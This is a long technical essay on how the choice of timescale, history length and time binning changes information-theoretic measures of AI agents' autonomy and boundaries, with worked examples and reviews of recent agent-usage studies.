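Rerunning the agent can provide some evidence of whether the log is missing channels. The analyst can restore the agent in a sandbox that blocks everything except the recorded channels, then compare its behaviour with a placebo rerun in which nothing is blocked. If the two differ consistently, the log is probably missing something that affects the agent, though the comparison won't show what.

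## How the timescale changes judgements of autonomy

Transfer entropy measures how much the environment adds to a prediction of what an agent does next. Autonomy measures describe how far the agent's own present state determines its next one. They depend even more on the length of the time step, because the present state of almost anything is a good guide to its state a moment later.

### Three measures

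In *Autonomy* (2008), Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues tentatively proposed two measures, and the same group defined a third. In all three, S_n and E_n are the states of the agent and its environment at step n.

- *Unconditioned autonomy*, I(S_{n+1}; S_n), is how well the agent's state predicts its next state. It suits an agent that fully controls its environment, where taking the environment into account would subtract the agent's own influence.
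- *Conditioned autonomy*, I(S_{n+1}; S_n | E_n), is how much the agent's state adds for somebody who already knows the environment's state. It suits an agent that can't influence its environment, because it removes any predictability that comes from the environment alone. The full version conditions on a longer history of the environment.
- *Non-trivial informational closure*, I(S_{n+1}; E_n) − I(S_{n+1}; E_n | S_n), is what the environment reveals about the agent's next state, minus the part that the agent's present state doesn't already contain. The subtracted part is the transfer entropy from environment to agent, with one step of history. Researchers often interpret a high value as a sign that the agent models its environment.

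Closure always equals unconditioned autonomy minus conditioned autonomy, so a timescale that distorts either of them can distort closure too.

Most agents fit neither of the two ideal cases. The build server's messages affect what the assistant does, and the assistant's "hold" affects what happens to the release. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that when influence runs both ways, it is unclear whether the agent or the environment caused an observed correlation.

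### A flag that the server controls

A simplified version of the assistant's status flag shows how much the timescale matters. Suppose the server sends a message at random moments, once a minute on average. Each message is "red" or "green" with equal probability and immediately overwrites the flag. Nothing else changes the flag, so the environment determines it entirely.

The probability that no message arrives within τ minutes is e^(−τ), and the flag then keeps its colour. If a message does arrive, the new colour matches the old one half the time. The flag therefore has a different colour after τ minutes with probability (1 − e^(−τ))/2, and its unconditioned autonomy is

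1 − h((1 − e^(−τ))/2).

After one second, the colour differs only 0.8% of the time, which gives 0.93 bits out of a possible 1. After one minute, it differs 32% of the time, which gives 0.10 bits. If each step is one message, the new colour is independent of the old one, so the result is 0 bits.

The flag has no control over its colour at any of these timescales. It scores highly at one second only because its colour rarely changes within a second, so the measure counts inertia as self-determination.

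Dividing by the length of the step doesn't solve this. Transfer entropy per step shrinks as the step gets shorter, so its rate can settle at a stable value. Unconditioned autonomy per step instead rises towards the flag's full entropy of 1 bit, so its rate grows without limit. That rate is 0.10 bits per minute with one-minute steps and 56 bits per minute with one-second steps. Using exact event times doesn't remove the problem either, because the analyst still has to choose how far ahead to predict.

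Conditioning on the environment can correct the error, but only if the environment variable contains the right information:

| Step | Unconditioned | Conditioned, variable holds the last message | Conditioned, variable is blank between messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 0.93 bits | 0 | 0.92 bits |
| 10 seconds | 0.61 bits | 0 | 0.52 bits |
| 1 minute | 0.10 bits | 0 | 0.04 bits |
| 1 message | 0 | 0 | 0 |

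If the variable holds the last message, it already reveals the flag's colour, so the flag's own state adds no information. If the variable records only messages that arrived during the latest step, it is blank 98% of the time with one-second steps, and then only the flag's current colour helps predict its next one. As with transfer entropy, the result depends on how empty bins are treated.

Using a longer history of the environment helps, but only gradually. With one-second steps and blanks, conditioning on the last minute of messages still leaves 0.34 bits, because more than a third of minutes contain no message. Conditioning on the last five minutes reduces this to 0.006 bits, but requires 300 entries of history, and few logs could provide enough data for that.

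With one-second steps and a variable that holds the last message, the flag has a closure of 0.93 bits, and the transfer entropy into it is zero because it has already copied everything the variable contains. On the usual interpretation, the flag models its environment and no longer depends on it. If each message is a step and counts as part of the past when it arrives, the same flag has a closure of zero and the transfer entropy is 1 bit per message.

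### What observation alone can't settle

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared autonomy measures on small neural networks that had evolved to solve a navigation task. She points out that a measure based on observed behaviour depends on the agent's environment as well as the agent. An agent may also never enter some of its possible states, so observation can't show how it would behave in them. Causal measures avoid this because the researcher sets the agent's state directly. Albantakis notes that observation and intervention can give significantly different assessments of how far an agent's internal states determine its behaviour.

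For example, suppose somebody changes the flag's colour by hand. If the server sends each message only once, the flag keeps the new colour until the next message arrives. If the software instead copies the server's latest status to the flag many times a second, the change disappears almost immediately. In normal operation, the flag shows the same colours in both cases, and its conditioned autonomy is zero if the environment variable holds the last message. Under intervention, the flag's state determines 0.93 bits of its state one second later when messages are sent once, and none when the status is copied continually.

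However, intervening doesn't remove the effect of the timescale. The flag that keeps its hand-set colour still scores 0.93 bits over one second but only 0.10 over one minute. The intervention also doesn't show that the flag decides anything, since the flag only stores information. Albantakis leaves open whether memories of the environment should count towards autonomy at all.

Autonomy is also hard to judge when the agent and its environment influence each other. Suppose every "hold" leads the programmers to fix their code, so the next build passes, and every "deploy" leads them to add a feature that breaks the next build. Passes and failures then alternate, as do the assistant's replies. Its next reply can be predicted perfectly from its last one, so its unconditioned autonomy is 1 bit per build. The next reply can also be predicted perfectly from the last build message, so its conditioned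 autonomy is zero. Nothing in the log shows which figure is more appropriate. Bertschinger and colleagues define a "causal" version of their measure to resolve this ambiguity, but it requires knowing how the agent and environment interact.

Even that version can't settle cases where the agent and environment determine the next state only in combination. The flag that flips on every "failed" message is one example. Its unconditioned autonomy is zero, but its conditioned autonomy is 1 bit, so its closure is −1. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that in such cases, the result can't be attributed to either side alone.

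### Ingel's reinforcement-learning experiments

Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, tracked these measures as artificial agents learned. They also split each measure into parts using partial information decomposition. This method divides what the agent's state and the environment's state reveal about the agent's next state into four parts: what only the agent's state reveals, what only the environment's state reveals, what both reveal (shared information), and what they reveal only in combination (synergy). The measures then become:

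- unconditioned autonomy = unique to the agent + shared
- conditioned autonomy = unique to the agent + synergy
- closure = shared − synergy

Ingel and colleagues suggest that the part unique to the agent may capture autonomy better than conditioned autonomy does, but they do not settle the question. There is no single agreed way to calculate the parts, but the two methods they used gave similar results.

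In their first experiment, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid where food appeared in the corners. It gained 10 points for reaching food and lost one for each move. The food had a 4% or 10% chance of disappearing at each step. The researchers defined the agent's state as the set of corners it might be heading for, because using its location would have mixed up where it was with what it intended to do.

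As the agent approached the best strategy, closure rose and both autonomy measures fell. At the 4% probability, the best strategy was always to go after the food, and the information unique to the agent fell to zero. A low autonomy score can therefore mean that an agent has learned to respond well to its environment.

The second experiment tested memory. The agent had to match the repeating pattern of symbols 2, 1, 1. The researchers hid each repetition with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1, and the agent could match a hidden repetition only by remembering the pattern. They trained 30 agents at each of 11 probabilities.

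Conditioned autonomy was a small share of the total information about the agent's next state when the pattern was visible at least half the time, but it made up most of the total when the pattern was hidden more often. Its share rose even though it fell in absolute terms, because the total fell faster. Even with the same timescale, conditioned autonomy would therefore fall if reported in bits and rise if reported as a percentage.

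In another test, some visible symbols were swapped for wrong ones. The more often the pattern had been hidden in training, the more closely the information unique to the agent's memory tracked its success in this noisier environment. This suggests that the measure reflects something about how an agent works. There was no such relationship when the whole pattern was changed to 2, 2, 2. The agents mostly copied the new pattern when they could see it and reverted to the old one when they couldn't.

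Each estimate in this second experiment came from 600 steps. The memory had 15 levels and the environment had six states, so there were 1,350 possible combinations of memory level, environment state and next memory level. The repetitive task probably produced only a small fraction of these, but the small sample could still have inflated the estimates.

Both experiments used a fixed step. The agent and environment advanced together, each symbol lasted one step, and the probability of food disappearing was defined per step. The results therefore allow comparisons between agents in the same environment, but the values depend on how often the researchers recorded the state. For the server-controlled flag, recording the colour once per message gives an unconditioned autonomy of zero, recording it twice gives 0.19 bits, and recording it ten times gives 0.71 bits.

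Ingel and colleagues mention another problem that affects agents' logs. In the measures, an observation influences the agent's next state, but in standard reinforcement learning it influences the current one. They expect this difference to have little effect if successive changes are not close in time, but an assistant often replies within seconds of a message. If each message is a step, pairing a message with the flag colour it has just set, instead of placing the message in an earlier step, reduces the measured flow from 1 bit to zero.

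A language-model agent also has no compact state like a memory with 15 levels. If an analyst uses the whole conversation as the agent's state, each new state contains the previous one word for word. Unconditioned autonomy then equals the entropy of the earlier conversation, whatever the agent does, and grows with every message. The analyst therefore has to choose a smaller set of variables, which raises the question of what counts as the agent.

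### Two agents that swap places

The choice of timescale can also reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose a busy agent receives 600 messages a day and its replies match them 60% of the time, while a quiet agent receives 12 a day and its replies match 95% of the time. As with the build server, each message is an independent coin flip.

| | Busy agent | Quiet agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information per message | 0.029 bits | 0.71 bits |
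| Information per day | 17.4 bits | 8.6 bits |

Correct calculations can rank the two agents' autonomy in opposite orders, depending on the timescale. The busy agent receives twice as much information from its environment per day as the quiet agent, so it seems less autonomous on a daily timescale. But the quiet agent seems far less autonomous when information is measured per message, because it receives about 25 times as much as the busy agent.

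The figure per message is closer to what people usually mean by control. If somebody changes a message from "passed" to "failed", the probability that the quiet agent deploys falls from 95% to 5%, while for the busy agent it falls only from 60% to 40%. The figure per message is therefore more useful to an operator who wants to know whether an agent will stop when told to. The daily figure measures how much the environment steers the agent in total, and it can rise just because more messages arrive.

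The reversal remains with exact event times, but it now mainly reflects timing rather than obedience. If each reply comes at a random moment within ten seconds of its message, timing contributes roughly 5 bits per reply for the busy agent and 11 for the quiet one, or about 3,200 and 130 bits a day. As in the build-server example, timing contributes far more to the total than obedience does, and it contributes more per reply when replies are rarer.

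Measuring information per action can reverse the comparison again. Suppose the quiet agent also takes 588 actions a day that have nothing to do with messages, so both agents take 600 actions. Its 8.6 bits are then 0.014 bits per action, about half the busy agent's 0.029. The quiet agent follows its instructions closely but does most of its work without any. Whether it is more or less autonomous depends on whether "autonomy" refers to how it treats instructions or how often it acts without them.

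### Turn duration as a measure of autonomy

Developers usually measure autonomy more simply, by how long an agent works before it stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the time from when Claude Code starts working on a turn until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

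Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause, because the rise was smooth and didn't jump with each new release. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool more and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved. It suggests that the later fall came from a doubling in the number of users and from people returning from holiday projects to more limited work tasks. The trend therefore reflects users and their tasks as well as the agent.

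Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A more capable model may finish the same work sooner, and subagents can shorten a turn by working in parallel. For example, four subagents that each work for ten minutes can finish in ten minutes instead of 40.

Turn length also depends on serving speed. Anthropic cites a fast mode for one of its models that generates text 2.5 times as fast. If generation takes up 88% of a 45-minute turn and tools the rest, the fast mode would cut the turn to about 21 minutes. That is shorter than the longest turns were before the increase, although the agent would do the same work with the same supervision.

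The 88% comes from *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), where it is the median share for single-turn sessions that used tools. The paper analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. The median turn lasted 63 seconds. The mean was 396 seconds, slightly more than the 90th percentile of 392, so a small number of very long turns dominate the mean. The difference between 63 and 45 seconds doesn't show that agents became more autonomous between the two studies, because the products and users also differ.

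Liu and colleagues report two other figures that give opposite impressions of the same agent. The agent initiated 87% of model calls, and so took most of the steps, but it spent about 80% of the clock time in a typical multi-turn session waiting for its user.

The 87% is less informative than it sounds because it depends only on the number of calls per turn, which averaged about eight. In the Copilot data, the first call in every turn counts as the user's and the rest count as the agent's. An agent that reads four files with four separate calls will therefore have a higher share than one that requests all four at once, even if both do the same work under the same instructions.

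Waiting can also distort the formal measures. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. If an agent waits an average of ten minutes for approval, its "waiting" state predicts its state one second later almost perfectly. Like the flag, the agent can score highly on unconditioned autonomy even though it can't continue without a person.

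Total running time has a different weakness, which is that running agents in parallel increases it. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, added up how long each person's Codex turns ran in a day. For the median OpenAI employee, the total was 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile, it was about 71 hours a day, possible only because several agents ran at once. In one week, 29% of OpenAI's users had at least five agents running simultaneously at some point. Parallel work can also shorten turns, so the same agents can look less autonomous by turn length and more autonomous by total running time.

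Counting actions avoids the effect of serving speed, so the fast mode would not change the counts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Prompts from users with little knowledge of their task led to about five actions, and those from experts led to about 12.

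The same study used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute them to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. This measure does not depend on clock time or the number of actions, but it does depend on what the model classifies as a decision. As one would expect, Claude took more actions per prompt when it made more of the decisions, with about eight when users kept control of how to do the work and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do.

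### Scheduled wake-ups and self-initiated action

All these figures are based on a person starting each turn, but long-running agents can also start work on a schedule. OpenClaw's timer, called a "heartbeat", wakes the agent at regular intervals, even if nobody has sent it a message.

A heartbeat can count as either internal or external, and the choice can completely change the result. Suppose an assistant answers 12 messages a day and also acts at each heartbeat. With a heartbeat every 30 minutes, 48 of its 60 daily activities are not responses to messages. So 80% of its activity is self-initiated if heartbeats count as internal, and none if they count as external. A developer could raise the 80% to 89% by halving the interval to 15 minutes, without changing the agent.

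In Anthropic's February study, a model rated the autonomy of nearly a million individual tool calls from 1 to 10, where a high score meant that the agent seemed to be operating independently. Routine system checks during heartbeats averaged 8.0, one of the highest scores in the study, but only 1.1 for risk. Because the ratings covered single calls, the high autonomy score doesn't rule out that the agent was simply following a developer's instructions.

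Information-flow measures also tend to count a regular heartbeat as internal, regardless of who set the timer, because the agent's past wake-ups already predict the next one. Shifting some wake-ups by a random amount would reveal the agent's dependence on the timer, because any activity the timer causes would shift with them.

It helps to separate when an agent acts from what it does, as with timing and type in the event-based measures. The moment can come from several places:

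| What starts the activity | What sets the moment |
| --- | --- |
| User's message | the user |
| Fixed heartbeat | the developer |
| Heartbeat with an interval the agent can edit | the developer at first, then possibly the agent |
| Immediate restart after each response | the harness |
| Agent's own timer or sleep command | the agent |

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, with no task. As soon as an agent finished a response, the software invoked it again with its earlier messages and thoughts. Szeider told the agent in the prompt that it could do what it wanted, that all activity had to originate from it, and that there were no external triggers, although the software's call at the start of each cycle was an external trigger.

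The agents' behaviour within each cycle is better evidence of self-direction. GPT-5 and o3 gave themselves projects in all six of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 explored philosophical questions about its own nature in all three of its runs. Every agent received the same prompt, so these differences probably came mainly from the models. The human operator's replies may also have contributed, but the operator wrote only when an agent sent a message.

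When each cycle counts as one step, the restart is the same every time and therefore carries no information. The prompt never changes either, so it has zero entropy, and no measure of information flow can detect its influence, however strongly it shapes the agent's behaviour. Szeider would have to vary the prompt to find out how much of the activity it caused.

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, did change the instructions, though not in a controlled experiment. They ran six agents for about twelve weeks with internet access, no assigned task and a limited budget. At first, the researchers set the heartbeat. A five-minute interval woke one agent dozens of times a night and used up most of its daily budget, so they lengthened the interval. They later let the agents change it.

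Masumori and colleagues classified each message an agent posted on Discord, a chat platform, as a reaction if somebody else had posted within the previous 15 minutes and as spontaneous otherwise. Early on, almost all messages were reactions. In late April, the researchers removed instructions telling the agents not to pursue independent goals and encouraging them to stay silent when idle. Spontaneous messages then increased steeply and became the majority. The researchers think removing these instructions probably caused much of this change, but they made other changes during the same period and can't separate the effects.

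The 15-minute limit is a choice of timescale, and its effect depends on how busy the chat is. Suppose an agent posts at random moments and ignores everybody else. If others post four times an hour at random, 37% of the agent's messages will count as spontaneous. If they post once an hour, 78% will. In May, the researchers limited the agents' spending, and the volume of messages fell while the spontaneous share stayed high. The quieter chat could partly explain why the share stayed high.

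The limit can also misclassify slow replies. If an agent read its messages only at hourly heartbeats and answered immediately, three quarters of the messages it answered would be more than 15 minutes old. Its replies to them would count as spontaneous unless somebody else had posted in the meantime. An agent that lengthened its heartbeat interval to save money could therefore appear more independent.

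A longer limit would catch more of these replies, but no fixed limit would catch every outside influence. One of the OpenLife agents built a small game largely because a stranger had asked for one in a forum comment. If the agent announced the game on Discord during a quiet hour, the announcement would count as spontaneous, even though an analyst who traced the agent's memory back to the comment would call it a response.

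## How the timescale changes where the agent's boundary falls

Autonomy measures compare an agent's state with its environment's, so the analyst must first assign each recorded variable to one or the other. The build-server assistant's replies clearly belong to the agent, and the build messages to its environment. The memory file and a second agent that the assistant calls for help could each go on either side.

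Researchers can try to find the agent's boundary from data in two ways. They can look for the group of variables that best predicts its own future, or for a set of variables that separates the inside from the outside. Both methods were developed for organisms, ecosystems and brains, so it is an inference that they also apply to language-model agents.

### Groups that predict their own future

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an individual is a group of variables that carries information from its past into its future. This definition is meant to help recognise living things without looking for a membrane or a genome. It makes individuality a matter of degree and allows one individual to exist inside another, as an ant does in a colony.

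They distinguish three forms, each measured by a quantity introduced earlier:

- *Organismal individuality* is unconditioned autonomy, or how well the system predicts itself. It is high for an organism that has absorbed a lot of information about its surroundings.
- *Colonial individuality* is conditioned autonomy. It suits microbes that regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings.
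- *Environmentally determined individuality* is transfer entropy from the environment, with one step of history. It picks out structures such as a vortex that a temperature difference creates in a fluid.

The new idea is to keep the data fixed and move the boundary. The analyst adds a variable V to the system and recalculates. If individuality rises and environmental determination falls, V probably belongs inside. Krakauer and colleagues show that environmental determination changes by

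−I(S_{n+1}; V_n | S_n) + I(V_{n+1}; E′_n | V_n, S_n, S_{n+1}),

where S_n and V_n are the states of the system and of V at step n, and E′ is the environment that remains. The first term is the flow from V that has become internal. The second is the flow into V from whatever is still outside. Moving the build server inside the boundary, for example, would make its messages internal, but would also bring in the influence of the programmers who change the code.

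This procedure has no natural stopping point, because the organismal and colonial measures never fall as the system grows. The server-controlled flag had an organismal score of 0.93 bits over one second. Adding an unrelated office light that switches on and off as rarely as the flag changes colour would double the total to 1.86 bits. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that finding a precise boundary requires a penalty on size, but they don't specify one.

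They also call the choice of timescale "instrumentally critical", because regularities are hard to see over very short or very long intervals. They doubt anyone can know the right timescale in advance, and expect the search for individuals to help reveal it.

In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) applied the measures to a simulation of evolving species. They ran it 10,000 times at each mutation rate and divided each group's organismal score by the number of species in the group. With that correction, the office light would leave the flag's score at 0.93. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher per species than single species. Near the mutation rate at which stable populations disappear, single species scored highest. When every species affected every other equally, no groups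 larger than two stood out, which is good evidence that the score reflects how the species interact.

However, the lag was always one generation, and Rajpal and colleagues leave other timescales to future work. In this model, a generation is the number of simulation time steps it takes, on average, to kill as many organisms as are currently alive, so it is longer when the population is larger.

*A coarse-graining account of individuality* (Bourrat, 2023) describes the task as predicting a system's state at a particular time horizon. A set of n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2^n − 2 ways, or 1,022 for a log with ten variables, and each division can be tested at any horizon. Bourrat thinks it implausible that one division would remain adequate across widely different horizons.

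### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside independent once the blanket's state is known, which means I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For the assistant, the sensory states would be messages and tool results, and the active states would be tool calls.

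The usual definition compares all these states at the same moment, which causes a problem for anything with a memory. At 09:10:00 in the build-server log, the flag is green because the build at 09:00:00 passed. No message or tool call is in progress, so the blanket is empty. Yet the flag always matches the server's record of its last build, so the two share 1 bit if builds pass half the time. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal blankets* that a same-moment blanket rules this out, because the inside can share no more information with the outside than it shares with the blanket.

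*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes a common response that separates fast variables from slow ones. Over a few seconds, the flag is effectively constant, so the blanket only has to account for fast events such as replies. Over longer periods, information accumulates in the flag and the same-moment condition need not hold, so this response preserves the blanket only over the short timescale.

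Another solution is to use histories. *Embracing sensorimotor history* (Virgo, Rosas and Biehl, 2022) argues that, under mild assumptions, inside and outside are independent given the whole history of sensory and active states. At 09:10:00, that history includes the "build passed" message that explains why the flag and the server agree. But the analyst has to keep enough of it. A 15-minute history would be long enough at 09:10:00 but too short at 09:19:00, when the message is 19 minutes old. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) also defines the boundary over paths through time, for an object "over the period of time that it is observed", so the length of observation is part of the definition.

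Rosas and colleagues build their blanket from two summaries. The first keeps only the information in the agent's past that helps predict the environment's next state, once the environment's own past is known. The second does the same with the roles of agent and environment reversed. If the assistant responds only to the latest build message, the second summary needs to keep only that message. The two summaries preserve the full transfer entropy in both directions.

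They prove that every division into two parts has a blanket of this kind, so finding one doesn't show that the division is a good one. A better test is how much the next states of the two parts still share once both pasts are known:

I(X_{t+1}; Y_{t+1} | past of X, past of Y).

If this leftover is zero, the blanket accounts for all the interaction. A positive value may mean that the two parts behave as a unit, or only that the analyst sampled them too rarely. The method also assumes discrete time. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unnatural in some cases, and an event log is one such case.

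Researchers disagree about how common blankets are. Aguilera and Buckley (2022) argue that the constant two-way interaction between living systems and their environments makes blankets highly unusual. Hesp (2022), in *Spatiotemporal constraints of causality*, argues that blankets emerge when subsystems interact locally and are separable in time. A language-model agent seems closer to Hesp's case than a brain is, because nothing new from outside normally reaches the model between its prompt and its output. For a single model call, the prompt is therefore close to a blanket by design, unless the model has a hidden input, such as the elapsed time that one experiment fed directly into a model's activations.

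### A note that the assistant reads 50 steps later

Suppose the assistant writes a one-bit note to a file, "red" or "green" with equal probability, and reads it 50 steps later to decide what to do. Nothing in between reveals the note's contents. The analyst measures the transfer entropy from the file to the assistant at the step after the read.

A 20-step history of the assistant doesn't include the write, so it can't predict the note. The file therefore supplies 1 bit and looks like part of the environment. A 60-step history includes the write and determines the note, so the file supplies no new information and looks like the assistant's own storage.

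Changing who writes to the file changes only the longer measurement:

| Source of the bit | 20 steps of history | 60 steps of history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File that only the assistant writes to | 1 bit | 0 |
| File in which a programmer reverses one note in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| File that two assistants write to equally often | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Build server | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the second row, the assistant's own write predicts the note 90% of the time, which leaves h(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty. In the third row, half the notes come from the other assistant and match the first assistant's last note only by chance, so the first assistant's past predicts the note 75% of the time and leaves h(0.25) = 0.81 bits. If the analyst treats both assistants as one system and includes both their histories, the file adds no new information, so it is storage for the pair but not fully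 storage for either assistant alone.

With the short history, all four sources look the same, and moving the boundary doesn't help tell them apart. If the system's state is the last 20 steps, moving the file inside the boundary lowers environmental determination by 1 bit, but so does moving the build server inside when its results are independent coin flips.

If the model's context is cleared between the write and the read, the log stays the same, so a 60-step history still gives zero. But the model can no longer see what it wrote and depends entirely on the file. If somebody secretly reversed the note, this assistant would follow the reversed version, while one that still had the original in its context might notice the discrepancy. An analyst who limits the history to what is in the model's context would again measure 1 bit. The full log shows that the bit originated with the assistant,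 but only the shorter history shows that the model needed the file to recover it.

It matters whether history is measured in steps or days, as well as how long it is. An assistant that takes 600 steps a day completes 50 steps in two hours, while one that takes 12 a day needs more than four days. With one day of history, the same file would look like part of the faster assistant's storage but part of the slower one's environment.

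Using a long history requires a lot of data, so the analyst can instead keep only the most recent write to the file, however long ago it happened. This works only if the analyst already suspects that the file matters.

### When a cause and its effect share a five-minute bin

Wide time bins can hide a boundary that exact times would show. Suppose the server's status changes at 10:01:00, the server sends a message at 10:01:01, and the assistant updates its flag at 10:01:11. The new status is equally likely to be "passed" or "failed", and the flag always matches it.

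At event resolution, the message is already in the past when the assistant updates the flag. Given the message, the server's status adds nothing to a prediction of the flag's colour, so the message stream separates the agent's inside from the outside. With a five-minute bin from 10:00 to 10:05, the status change, the message and the flag update all fall in the same bin. Nothing before 10:00 predicts the new status or the new colour, yet the two always agree. Conditioning on the past therefore leaves 1 bit of mutual information between them, and the server and assistant look directly coupled.

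Economists have long known about this effect. In 1988, the economist Clive Granger called the pooling of data over time a "well-known reason" for apparent instantaneous causation. Fan and colleagues quote him in a presentation of *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Temporally Aggregated I.I.D. Data* (Fan, Gong and Zhang, 2024), which studies the effect.

Counting the current bin's message as part of the blanket would solve the problem here, but the analysis would no longer show the direction of influence. This fix can also fail if a bin contains more than one message. Suppose two builds finish in the same bin, and the analyst records the server's final status, the flag's final colour, and whether any message contained "failed". In a quarter of such bins, both builds passed and there is no uncertainty. In the other three quarters, the last build passed one time in three, and the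 message variable doesn't show whether it did. The flag still matches the server every time, so 0.75 × h(1/3) = 0.69 bits seem to bypass the messages. Recording the last message instead of "any failed" would reduce this to zero.

*On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (Luo, Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar problem in biology. Two genes can be independent given a third in individual cells but become dependent when a measurement pools many cells. The paper proves that pooling is guaranteed to preserve such relations only if the pooling is linear, like a sum or an average, and the genes affect one another linearly. This result concerns pooling over cells, not time, but an assistant's choice between "deploy" and "hold" would not meet the linearity condition.

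Pooling can also hide a connection. In an example from *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025), aspirin at hour 0 cures a headache at hour 2, and a headache at hour 8 causes absence from work at hour 10. If one variable covers headaches at both times, aspirin is related to headaches and headaches to absence, but aspirin is unrelated to absence. Someone running a standard search for causes would then conclude that absence causes headaches. A variable covering a whole day's messages could mislead in the same way if the server affects only the morning's messages and the assistant responds only to the evening's.

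Repeating the test with narrower bins can show whether a coupling comes from the sampling. If the flag changes 11 seconds after the server does, 96% of flag changes fall in the same five-minute bin as the server update they follow, but only 82% fall in the same one-minute bin, and none fall in the same ten-second bin. A leftover coupling that disappears as the bins shrink is not evidence that the server and assistant form a unit.

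*seq2cause* (2026), a method for finding causes in event sequences, attributes much of the apparent simultaneity in event logs to limited time resolution and batching. Both affect agents, because logs round times and harnesses deliver queued messages together. Numbering events in order keeps them from sharing a time bin, but a lag of one step can then mean a second or 19 minutes. *Causal-Audit* (2026) warns that such uneven gaps disrupt tests that assume a fixed delay.

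### A subagent that reports once an hour

Suppose the assistant shares an investigation with a subagent, and each holds a one-bit conclusion about whether the database caused a failure. The two conclusions start as independent coin flips. Once an hour, the agents exchange conclusions, and each continues with the one it received. Nothing else changes their conclusions.

The organismal scores, averaged over many such sessions, depend heavily on the lag:

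| Lag | Each agent alone | Both agents together, per agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 0.93 bits | 0.97 bits |
| 1 hour | 0 | 1 bit |
| 2 hours | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Only one in 60 one-minute intervals includes an exchange, so each agent's state is a good predictor of its own state a minute later. After an hour, each agent holds the conclusion the other held at the start, so only the combined state of the pair predicts its own future. After two hours, each agent holds its original conclusion again.

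The pair never scores lower than the separate agents, so the decision again depends on a penalty for combining them. If the analyst subtracts 0.1 bits from the pair's score for drawing one boundary around both agents, they count as two individuals at one minute, one at an hour, and two again at two hours. The example is artificial, because real conclusions would change during an investigation, but any regular exchange could cause a milder version of this reversal.

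For the blanket test, suppose instead that the subagent reaches a new conclusion ten minutes before each report, and the assistant acts on that conclusion two minutes after receiving the report. With exact times or one-minute bins, the reports separate the two agents, so they count as neighbours. With two-hour bins, most conclusions fall in the same bin as the action they lead to, and the agents look like parts of a single system. The two tests can therefore disagree even when both use "two hours", because that figure is how far ahead the analyst predicts in the individuality test but the width of the time bins in the blanket test.

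The way events are logged can also determine where the agent's boundary falls, before any calculation. If a system records a subagent's whole run as one tool call, the subagent will look like any other tool. Two agents that share a file would look directly coupled, even at event resolution, if the log left the file out.

Riedl's experiment with guessing groups comes closest to a test of this kind on language-model agents. But it didn't search for a boundary, and its rounds had no fixed duration, so it can't show whether the same groups would hold together over minutes or hours.

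### Real units or the analyst's choice

One response to these shifting boundaries is that there is a different real unit at each horizon. Krakauer and colleagues explicitly allow for this, since they want their method to find organelles within cells, and cells within bodies and populations. On this view, two agents could form an individual over an hour but not over a minute.

The objection is that the boundary then depends on the analyst's settings. Someone who wants to treat the memory file as external could choose 20 steps of history. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, accepts some of this dependence by treating a blanket's strength as a matter of degree, relative to the observer and the scale of observation.

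The objection is weak for history length and time resolution. A 60-step history includes everything in a 20-step history, and exact times include all the information in five-minute bins. If the results differ and there is enough data for both, the more detailed measurement is the better guide. The server affected the assistant only through messages. The note in the file came from the assistant, so choosing a 20-step history to put the file outside the agent would be a mistake about where the information came from.

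The objection is stronger for the horizon. A prediction one minute ahead doesn't include a prediction one hour ahead, so neither result corrects the other. But the analyst only partly controls the answer. Once the horizon and the charge are fixed, the data determine the score, and a boundary that holds over a wide range of horizons is a better candidate for a real unit than one that appears at a single lag. With the 0.1-bit charge, the two agents that exchange conclusions form one individual at every lag from two minutes to an hour and 58 minutes. Their separation at exactly two hours is a coincidence of the schedule. A much larger charge would keep them apart at every lag, so the result still depends on the analyst's choice of charge.

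Bourrat takes a middle position, in which higher-level individuals are summaries of lower-level processes, but limits on measurement and computing can make these summaries indispensable. For example, with 100 operations, a researcher can follow ten separate entities for ten time steps, or two groups for 50. Biologists therefore have good reason to treat a multicellular organism as if it were a basic unit, a status Bourrat calls "quasi-ontological".

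This position also requires a grouping to hold for more than one trait. Cells that follow the same food gradient can look like one organism until they respond differently to light. Similarly, two agents that share a timer may look like one unit if the analyst measures only when they act, but may look separate once the analyst also measures what they do.

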